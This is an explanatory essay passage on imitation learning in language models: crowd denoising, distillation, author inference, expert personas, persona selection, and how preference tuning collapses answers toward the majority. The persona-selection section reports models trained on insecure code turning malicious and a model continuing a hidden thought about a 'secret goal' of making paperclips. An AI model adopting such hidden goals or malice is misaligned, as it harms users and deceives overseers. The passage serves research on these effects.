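To control what each contributor knew, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts that took its structure from Wikidata but used fictional names. They created simulated experts who knew some of the facts and believed false versions of the rest, then generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each expert's beliefs. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on this text and asked it to complete facts.

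In the denoising test, every expert wrote about everything and made independent errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model completed over 80 percent of them correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it did little better than a single expert. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was the most common.

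For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each simulated expert uneven knowledge of them. The experts knew either 1 or 10 percent of all the facts and tended to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy. But the experts were quite disciplined, since even those who strayed most were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about. The false beliefs also seem to have been random substitutions, so the test doesn't show how well selection works when most non-experts share the same myth.

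Abreu and colleagues also tested skill generalization, their term for a model's ability to combine what different experts know. If one expert knows only who founded a company and another knows only where that person was born, neither can say where the company's founder was born. A model might be able to, if it learns both facts in a compatible form and has seen enough examples of chaining facts.

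This experiment used a newer model with a billion parameters and experts who made no errors. The training text included up to 80,000 chained facts, each known to a single expert. With all 80,000, the model answered 34 percent of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Describing the individual facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37 percent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, raised it to over 60 percent. Once that step is written, some expert could answer each remaining question, so the task becomes one of selection.

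Cunningham gives a possible example from real text. GPT-3 could answer questions fairly well in Catalan, although only about 0.02 percent of its training text was Catalan. In principle, it could therefore tell someone in Catalan a fact that no Catalan speaker knows.

Adding contributors doesn't always help. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations from better and worse human operators. On one task, a set drawn equally from both groups needed 13 percent more demonstrations than predicted from the value of each group's data alone. Developers can also do some of the selection themselves. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes training on machine-written text for use in an expert domain. Test loss barely fell when every example had equal weight, but began to fall once the method learned which examples to favour.

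### When people share the same mistakes

Majority voting can't correct an error that most voters make. *Odds Law* (2026) makes this precise for voters who share influences such as training or blind spots. Each voter has some chance of being right, which depends on the kind of question. As the number of voters grows, the majority ends up right on every question where that chance is above one half and wrong on every question where it is below. If a fifth of questions involve a myth that fools 60 percent of people, adding more voters won't stop the majority from getting that fifth wrong.

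Milder dependence still reduces the benefit of having many voters. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the vote share of n voters varies about as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above 5.

A majority vote among language models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026),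 which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of shared human errors in language models, coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training data. The paper distinguishes these falsehoods from ordinary failures to learn. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the answer is 152,643) because it was bad at multiplication, and a better imitator would make fewer such errors. But a better imitator might be more likely to produce imitative falsehoods, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

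TruthfulQA tested models at temperature zero on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse, and the biggest model in one family was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, which suggests that the misconceptions caused their worse results on the original questions.

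The 58 percent doesn't measure how often GPT-3 misled people in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues tried many of the questions on GPT-3 while writing them and discarded those it consistently got right. *DISCO* (2025) explains that the test's creators have since cut it to 791 questions and now recommend having models choose between the best correct and the best incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove superficial cues that can give away the answers in such tests.

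Newer chatbots repeat far fewer popular errors. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four of them whether 50 myths were true, such as the idea that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8 percent of the myths, a Llama 3.3 model 22 percent and GPT-4o 24 percent. In the human figures they used for comparison, people endorsed 51 and 63 percent. The models were more likely to agree when a statement began with "I truly believe."

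So a model trained on human text can endorse fewer myths than people do. But these results don't show that imitation alone corrects myths, since all four models had also had post-training. Koopman and Zuccon say the cause is hard to determine and note that the training data may have contained more text debunking the myths than endorsing them.

A model may also give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 125 prompts that asserted a falsehood in various ways. The model went along with the falsehood 29 times. In 25 of these cases, the researchers could detect the true answer in its internal activity, but the model gave the answer that the prompt made more likely.

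### Copying a stronger model

In a process called distillation, developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model instead of on text from a crowd of people. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

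At first the results looked excellent. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But a test of factual knowledge, Natural Questions, gave a different picture:

| Student's size | No imitation | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
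| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Training on varied conversations made the students worse at the test, but training on questions like those in the test closed much of their gap with ChatGPT.

The students had copied ChatGPT's style. The base model produced a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and training on 150 million tokens raised this to 81 percent. Two answers from ChatGPT agreed on using a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. A student could therefore sound as confident as ChatGPT while being wrong, and raters without expertise often didn't notice.

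Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, which used roughly a thousand times as much text as their imitation data contained. Style is easier to pick up because almost every example displays it, whereas a particular fact may appear once or never. They also warn that training a model on answers it lacks the knowledge to support may teach it to guess.

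Later work shows that distillation can transfer skill when the data cover the task well. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to write proofs that computer programs are correct. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 39 percent of tasks after learning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 percent after learning from the weaker o4-mini. Students can sometimes outperform their teachers, according to *QVAC Genesis III* (2026). It cites Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained partly on data from other models that revised their own drafts. The same paper notes that distillation methods commonly discard incorrect answers before training. This filtering goes beyond plain imitation because it adds a measure of success.

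The strongest model isn't necessarily the best teacher, according to *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026). *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) likewise found that a source model's capability didn't explain how much its text helped a student. The researchers suspect that the text has to suit what the student has already learned, but they didn't measure this directly. The student's size also matters. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that one distillation method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as students got larger.

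### Finding what nobody knew

Removing mistakes, choosing the right specialist and combining facts all depend on knowledge that people already have. Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Cunningham describes how a model that imitates people might discover something they missed. Suppose it learns from centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be in June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, but if it has to complete a record of where someone observed Venus in June, it might use the cycle and be more accurate. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people this way.

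AI systems have since made discoveries, and in 2026 they settled several famous open problems in mathematics. But their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than imitation, so we can't tell from these successes how far imitation alone could have gone.

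## How does a model settle whose behaviour to copy?

A model trained on many people's text can write like a professor in one document and like a teenager in the next, instead of blending everyone in every sentence. It can do this because the text so far usually contains clues about who is writing, such as the vocabulary, the spelling and the quality of the reasoning, and using those clues improves the model's predictions.

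*Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit, where a few Reddit-like sentences could push the model's predictions towards Reddit. With individual authors in place of websites, the formula is:

p(next token | text so far) = the sum over authors a of p(next token | text so far, a) · p(a | text so far)

A perfect predictor averages over the authors who might have written the text, weighting each author's way of continuing it by the probability that they wrote the text so far. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the author's share of the training data times the chance that they would have written that text. A model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly to be a perfect predictor, but its probabilities have to match the result.

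Suppose experts wrote 10 percent of the programs in the training data and novices wrote the rest. Each line has a 95 percent chance of being bug-free if an expert wrote it and a 60 percent chance if a novice did. The probability that a program is by an expert and its first three lines are bug-free is 0.10 × 0.95³ = 0.086. For a novice, it is 0.90 × 0.60³ = 0.194. After three bug-free lines, the chance that an expert is writing is therefore 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.194), or about 31 percent.

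| Program so far | Chance the author is an expert | Chance the next line is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 63.5% |
| Three clean lines | 31% | 71% |
| Ten clean lines | 92% | 92% |
| Three clean lines, then a buggy one | 5% | 62% |

A clean line multiplies the odds that the author is an expert by about 1.6, while a buggy line divides them by 8, so it takes four or five clean lines to offset one buggy line. The last column can never go above 95 percent, because no context can point to an author better than the best one in the data.

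When a model writes a long program, each line it writes becomes part of the context for the next. If it samples faithfully, the result is the same as picking an author at random at the start and imitating them throughout. About one program in ten reads like an expert's from start to finish, and the rest read like a novice's. An early bug makes later bugs more likely, even if the model produced the first one by chance.

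### Do models really track skill?

Nobody tells an ordinary language model how competent each author is, so it would have to learn to estimate this. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games, without the players' ratings. A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, then distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. A similar probe on an untrained network was 69.3 percent accurate, so some of the information is easy to extract from the game record.

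To find out whether the network uses its estimate of player skill, Karvonen derived a "skill vector" that separates its activity in strong players' games from its activity in weak players' games. Subtracting this vector while the network played cut its win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. Adding it raised the win rate only slightly, to 72.3 percent. But when every game began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7 percent of the time, and adding the vector raised this to 43.2 percent. Plausibly, the network treats random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game as they would.

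The Maia chess networks don't have to estimate skill because the original project trained a separate network for each rating level, and Maia-2 and Maia-3 are each a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Maia-3, the latest version, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts the move the person played 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. No model can get close to 100 percent for amateurs because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

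Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied what a low rating changes inside Maia-2. They chose positions where the network blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The network apparently represents the threat at every setting, but at low settings it predicts the move of a player who missed it.

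The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Some of that gain may be new learning, since they trained the layer on the right moves. But amplifying internal features for the relevant concepts, without retraining the network, also raised the share to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random features. A model that imitates a weak player can therefore be capable of much better play.

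Code models also continue in the style of what they are given. In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that Codex, an early code model, wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, and that the gap grew with model size. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported that a single potential bug in an unfinished program could more than halve a model's success rate. But the models in that study had to finish the program that contained the bug, so even an excellent programmer would have had to work around it.

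In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to 546 real bugs that programmers had later fixed. On average, the models wrote a buggy line about as often as a correct one. In 44 percent of the buggy cases, they reproduced the original bug exactly. This suggests they had memorized the faulty line rather than inferred that the programmer was careless.

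*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing agents working near secure code with agents working near insecure code. In tasks where the neighbouring applications were unrelated to the one the agent was writing, the average gap in security was still 7.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most affected model, had a gap of 12.5 percent. In C and C++ projects, where the agents had to build on the surrounding code, the average gap was 35.4 percent. The 7.8 percent gap is probably closer to the effect of imitation alone, because insecure code that an agent has to use can cause problems in other ways.

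### Asking for quality by name

Developers can also label the training data so that the model doesn't have to infer whose behaviour to copy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this method to CTRL, a 2019 language model whose training documents began with codes for details such as their source. Users could then choose a code to steer what the model wrote.

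Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to quality in *Introspective X Training*. They had another language model rate documents on a five-point scale, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each one. Labelling only the documents about mathematics and code raised the average test score of a model with 7.5 billion parameters from 43.1 to 48.7. The researchers also tried the labels on a model trained without them, and this comparison showed that the gain came from training with the labels.

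In another experiment, researchers continued training an existing model on a broad mixture of text. The average score was 46.8 with ordinary training and 53.1 with labels. The prompt also matters, since models trained with labels did only about as well as ordinary ones on tests of mathematics and code when the prompt contained no label.

In reinforcement learning, the label can be a number. A Decision Transformer is a network that learns from recorded attempts at a task. During training, it is given the reward earned over the rest of each attempt and learns to predict the next action. To use it, someone enters the reward they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closer to imitation than to ordinary reinforcement learning, and notes that the dataset limits what the network can do.

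Asking for a high reward can backfire when rewards depend on luck. Suppose half the people in the data chose a safe option that always gives a reward of 60, and half took a gamble that gives 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone who earned 100 had gambled, so a network asked for 100 will always gamble and earn 10 on average, less than the 35 it would earn by copying a random person. A network asked for "at least 50" would choose the safe option 91 percent of the time and earn about 55. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that such failures occur when the definition of success doesn't match the real goal, and that imitating successes is a cautious way to improve when it does.

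*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that asking for a higher reward than anyone in the data achieved is asking the network to extrapolate, and that the training objective doesn't constrain what the network does in response. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) adds that the requested reward should be both high and present in the data, which no single preset number can ensure.

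Anyone could ask Maia-3 to play like someone rated 4000 by entering that number, although the strongest people are rated around 3000. The model represents a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for 0 and one for 5000, so 1500 is 70 percent the first and 30 percent the second. At 4000, it might extend the trend it learned from weaker to stronger players, but it has no human games at that level to learn from. Karvonen's experiment gives some reason for caution, because adding too much of the skill vector made that network produce illegal moves and random characters.

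A request can thus get a model to copy the best contributors, but it won't necessarily make the model better than them. Some chess models outperformed the players they learned from because sampling at a low temperature removed scattered mistakes, without anyone asking the models for a higher rating.

### Does it help to tell a model that it is an expert?

Many people try to get better answers from chatbots by starting with "You are an expert in…". Author inference suggests this helps only a little, because novices can claim to be experts too. In the programming example, suppose half of the experts' programs and a fifth of the novices' begin with such a claim. The claim then raises the chance that the author is an expert from 10 to 22 percent, and the chance of a clean line from 63.5 to about 68 percent. Three clean lines raise both chances more. Chatbots have also had post-training that rewards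 good answers, which may leave less room for improvement.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Telling a model it was an expert helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result. When told it was a moderately specialized expert, such as one in "ancient history" rather than "history", it improved on 37 percent of the tasks and did significantly worse on none. But Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22 percent of the tasks when told it was a highly specialized expert, and better on half as many.

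Averaged over models and tasks, each step up in how well the expert's field matched the question added just 0.2 percentage points to accuracy. The gain should have been much larger if the models were carefully inferring how much an author knows. Irrelevant details sometimes mattered far more, and giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical effect, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result from twelve names or six colours.

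Expert prompts can also make a model less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, even the shortest expert prompts lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 68.0 percent, and long ones to 66.3. They suggest that the prompt puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. Long expert prompts did improve scores for writing and for extracting information from text. In two models that had learned from another model's reasoning, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise fitted the question, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the claim to be an expert.

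Studies of open-ended questions find that expert prompts change the character of an answer more than its correctness. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, ran each task with and without the role, and had another model score the answers. The role raised scores for expert depth by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models, but left them unchanged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correctness scores rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.6 for Claude. Scores for following explicit instructions, such as a word limit, fell by 17 to 30 points across all eight models. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also found, on 1,140 questions, that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear.

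*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), by contrast, reports 12 to 44 percent higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks when prompts include a role. But its prompts also told the models to reason step by step, which can improve accuracy by itself, so this is weak evidence for the role alone. Overall, telling a current chatbot that it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate, though it may be useful when someone wants a more technical answer.

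### Agents, simulators and predictors

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argued that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a document's likely writer, even though its training data as a whole reflect no consistent beliefs or goals. Karvonen's chess network fits this view, but estimating skill is much simpler than modelling someone's beliefs. The effect of names and favourite colours suggests that models also pick up on cues that are weak evidence about the writer.

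*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes a related account in which a base model resembles a physics engine and the characters in its text resemble objects the engine simulates. On this view, the model has no goals of its own, though its characters can, and it can simulate an honest person as readily as a liar. It is therefore a mistake to ask what the model believes without saying which character is speaking. An obvious objection is that developers then train most models for purposes other than prediction, so a finished chatbot may no longer be a neutral simulator.

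In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued instead that predicting what people write can demand more intelligence than writing it. A scientific paper may report in one sentence a result that took months of experiments, and a perfect predictor would have to anticipate that result. The programming example is a milder case, in which predicting well requires knowing about everyone who might be writing. If an expert predicted the first line of an unknown program by assuming that the author writes as well as they do, their average log penalty would be 1.13. Taking both experts and novices into account would reduce it to 0.66.

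This argument is about the lowest possible loss, and real training may stop far short of it. If a model can't work out the result of an experiment, it can only spread its probability over the possible results, much as an uninformed person would. The argument shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not how far a particular model will get.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

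A chatbot usually answers in much the same voice whoever is asking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, explain this in *The Persona Selection Model* by extending the ideas of Andreas, janus and others. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a chatbot behaves more like a single invented person than a crowd, and that person's traits depend on what the developer rewarded.

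In a strong version of this view, post-training works like additional evidence about the author. Training a model to give a certain answer increases the weight it gives to characters who would have given that answer. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code without being asked also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The same kind of training no longer had this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice.

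Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. In versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way, researchers found an internal feature that controls much of the bad behaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it was present before post-training.

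The Assistant can also be a caricature. Researchers wrote the start of a hidden thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this response. The model probably drew on what people have written about AI.

Some behaviour is harder to explain if the model is a neutral simulator. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user promised a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences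 seem to have affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, besides the Assistant character, might shape the model's behaviour. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that goal.

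Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is right, and they expect that much more post-training could make models less like any character in the original data. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play in chess and Go with no human games to imitate, so not every skill has to come from a character the model has read about. Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues write that they didn't notice their account becoming a worse guide to chatbots' behaviour.

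## Why does preference tuning favour the majority's answer?

Even a model that always plays the same helpful assistant can answer most questions in many ways. Preference tuning makes the answers that raters like more likely. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another, then with the settings developers normally use, the model that scores best in training gives the first answer almost every time, rather than 60 percent of the time.

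### The best possible tuned model

In RLHF, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward of π's answers − β · D(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref, the reference model, is the model before preference tuning. D is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Write r(y) for the reward of answer y. Since D is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), the developer is maximizing the average of

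r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π*. DPO has the same optimum.

Perfect training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model answers 2, 4 and 10 with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0:

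| β | Says 2 | Says 4 | Says 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 29.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 78.4% | 17.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

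*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true of the probabilities, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

To turn raters' choices into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

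P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the tuned model's odds of giving A rather than B are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, it gives A 60 percent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98 percent of the time.

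| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result for two answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability after tuning is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning sharpens the raters' votes very strongly, raising each share to a power between 10 and 100.

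Preference tuning doesn't always make the majority's answer the most common one. If the reference model gives B 90 percent of the time and 60 percent of raters prefer A, the tuned model gives A 87 percent of the time at β = 0.1, but it still gives B more often if β is above about 0.18.

More often, the reference model and the raters favour the same answer, so its popularity counts twice, once in the model and once in the ratings. Suppose the reference model has learned the 50/30/20 split, and raters choose between any two answers in the same proportions, so that 2 beats 4 by five votes to three. Even at β = 1, tuning squares the original shares and rescales them to total 100 percent, which raises 2 to 66 percent. At β = 0.1, it raises the shares to the 11th power before rescaling, and 2 reaches 99.6 percent.

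This can also make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60 percent of the preferred solutions use one method and 40 percent use another, but only the second method works. At β = 0.1, a model that started out using both equally would use the second in 1.7 percent of its attempts. It would have a 24 percent chance of trying that method at least once in 16 attempts.

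### Do the raters really disagree?

Favouring the majority's answer is harmful if the minority really wants something different, but it can help if the disagreement is mostly noise. For some of their experiments, Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37 percent of the time. They cite work attributing much of this disagreement to random error, which a majority vote removes.

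*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistent individual raters are by asking ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of the 75 comparisons.

Suppose each rater had a settled preference and reported it correctly with the same probability each time. That probability would have to be 80 percent for two reports to agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A question on which everyone truly preferred A would then produce an 80/20 split in the data, and a model that always gave A would represent the raters correctly. The study is small, but it shows that a split vote is weak evidence that raters' opinions differ.

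The votes alone can't distinguish these cases if each rater judges each pair only once. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the majority's takeover "preference collapse". It aims to make a model's probabilities match the preferences in its reward model, but requires this only for questions that depend on personal opinion and have no single correct answer.

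### Giving variety its own setting

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. This may seem odd, because without any penalty the best possible model would give only the answer with the highest reward. Their complaint is that β controls two things at once. The penalty can be written as

−β · D(π‖π_ref) = β · entropy of π − β · cross-entropy of π and π_ref

Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely they are under the reference model, so penalizing it keeps the model from writing nonsense. β scales both the cross-entropy penalty and the entropy bonus, so lowering it to give the reward more influence also reduces the incentive for variety.

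Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. For two answers, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

With α = 1, a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. But the reference model also has much less influence. With β = 0.1, its probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, so a garbled answer that was ten billion times less likely than a good one becomes only ten times less likely. The reward then has to rule out the nonsense. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1.

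They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. Raising a DPO model's temperature makes its text more varied, but the text quickly becomes incoherent because temperature acts on each token separately. Soft Preference Learning has an effect similar to raising the temperature over complete answers. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. It also beat three other common sampling methods on six of the nine.

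On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the new method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10 percent and DPO at a higher temperature by 4 percent. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. More variety also lowered the success rate when the model had only one attempt, because it used its most promising approach less often.

### When several answers are equally good

Variety can also disappear when everyone agrees about quality. If two answers have the same reward, tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30 percent of the time, by a rare one 2 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. If training rewards both methods equally and removes all the errors, the shares become 94 and 6 percent. The rare method is still 15 times less likely, and GX-Chen and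 colleagues show that no choice of β changes this.

This matters most for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a simple case by rewarding a model with 3 billion parameters for answering either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

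That is more extreme than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the model learns. They consider a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, trained in many tiny steps to increase its average reward. For any two answers i and j,

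rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the current probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the model's average reward. If two correct answers have equal rewards, the more common one gets the larger boost because the model produces it more often.

Suppose the model starts out giving one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another correct answer 10 percent of the time, and a wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If training follows this equation until the model is right 99 percent of the time, it gives the two correct answers about 95 and 4 percent of the time. Their ratio has grown from 3 to 24, although both always earned the same reward.

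This account is compatible with explanations based on the KL penalty, though Sinha and colleagues present it as a rival. The equation describes training for reward alone. Adding a KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 3, and perfect training would eventually restore it, but the ratio may never get there if the penalty is weak or training stops early.

Their remedy divides each reward by the share of recent attempts that produced the same answer, so that rare correct answers get larger rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary training settled on one, while the modified version found all four. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid, where the modified version reduced the distance from the target distribution by 29 percent.

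The method trains the model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, so the best answer can become rare when there are many mediocre ones. If one answer earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, a model that meets this target gives the best answer only 9 percent of the time. The method also requires a way to tell when two attempts have the same outcome, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

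GX-Chen and colleagues have a different remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for a good answer and finds z, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. With β = 0.01, the rare solution above needs a bonus of only 0.01 · ln 15, or about 0.027, to become as likely as the common one.

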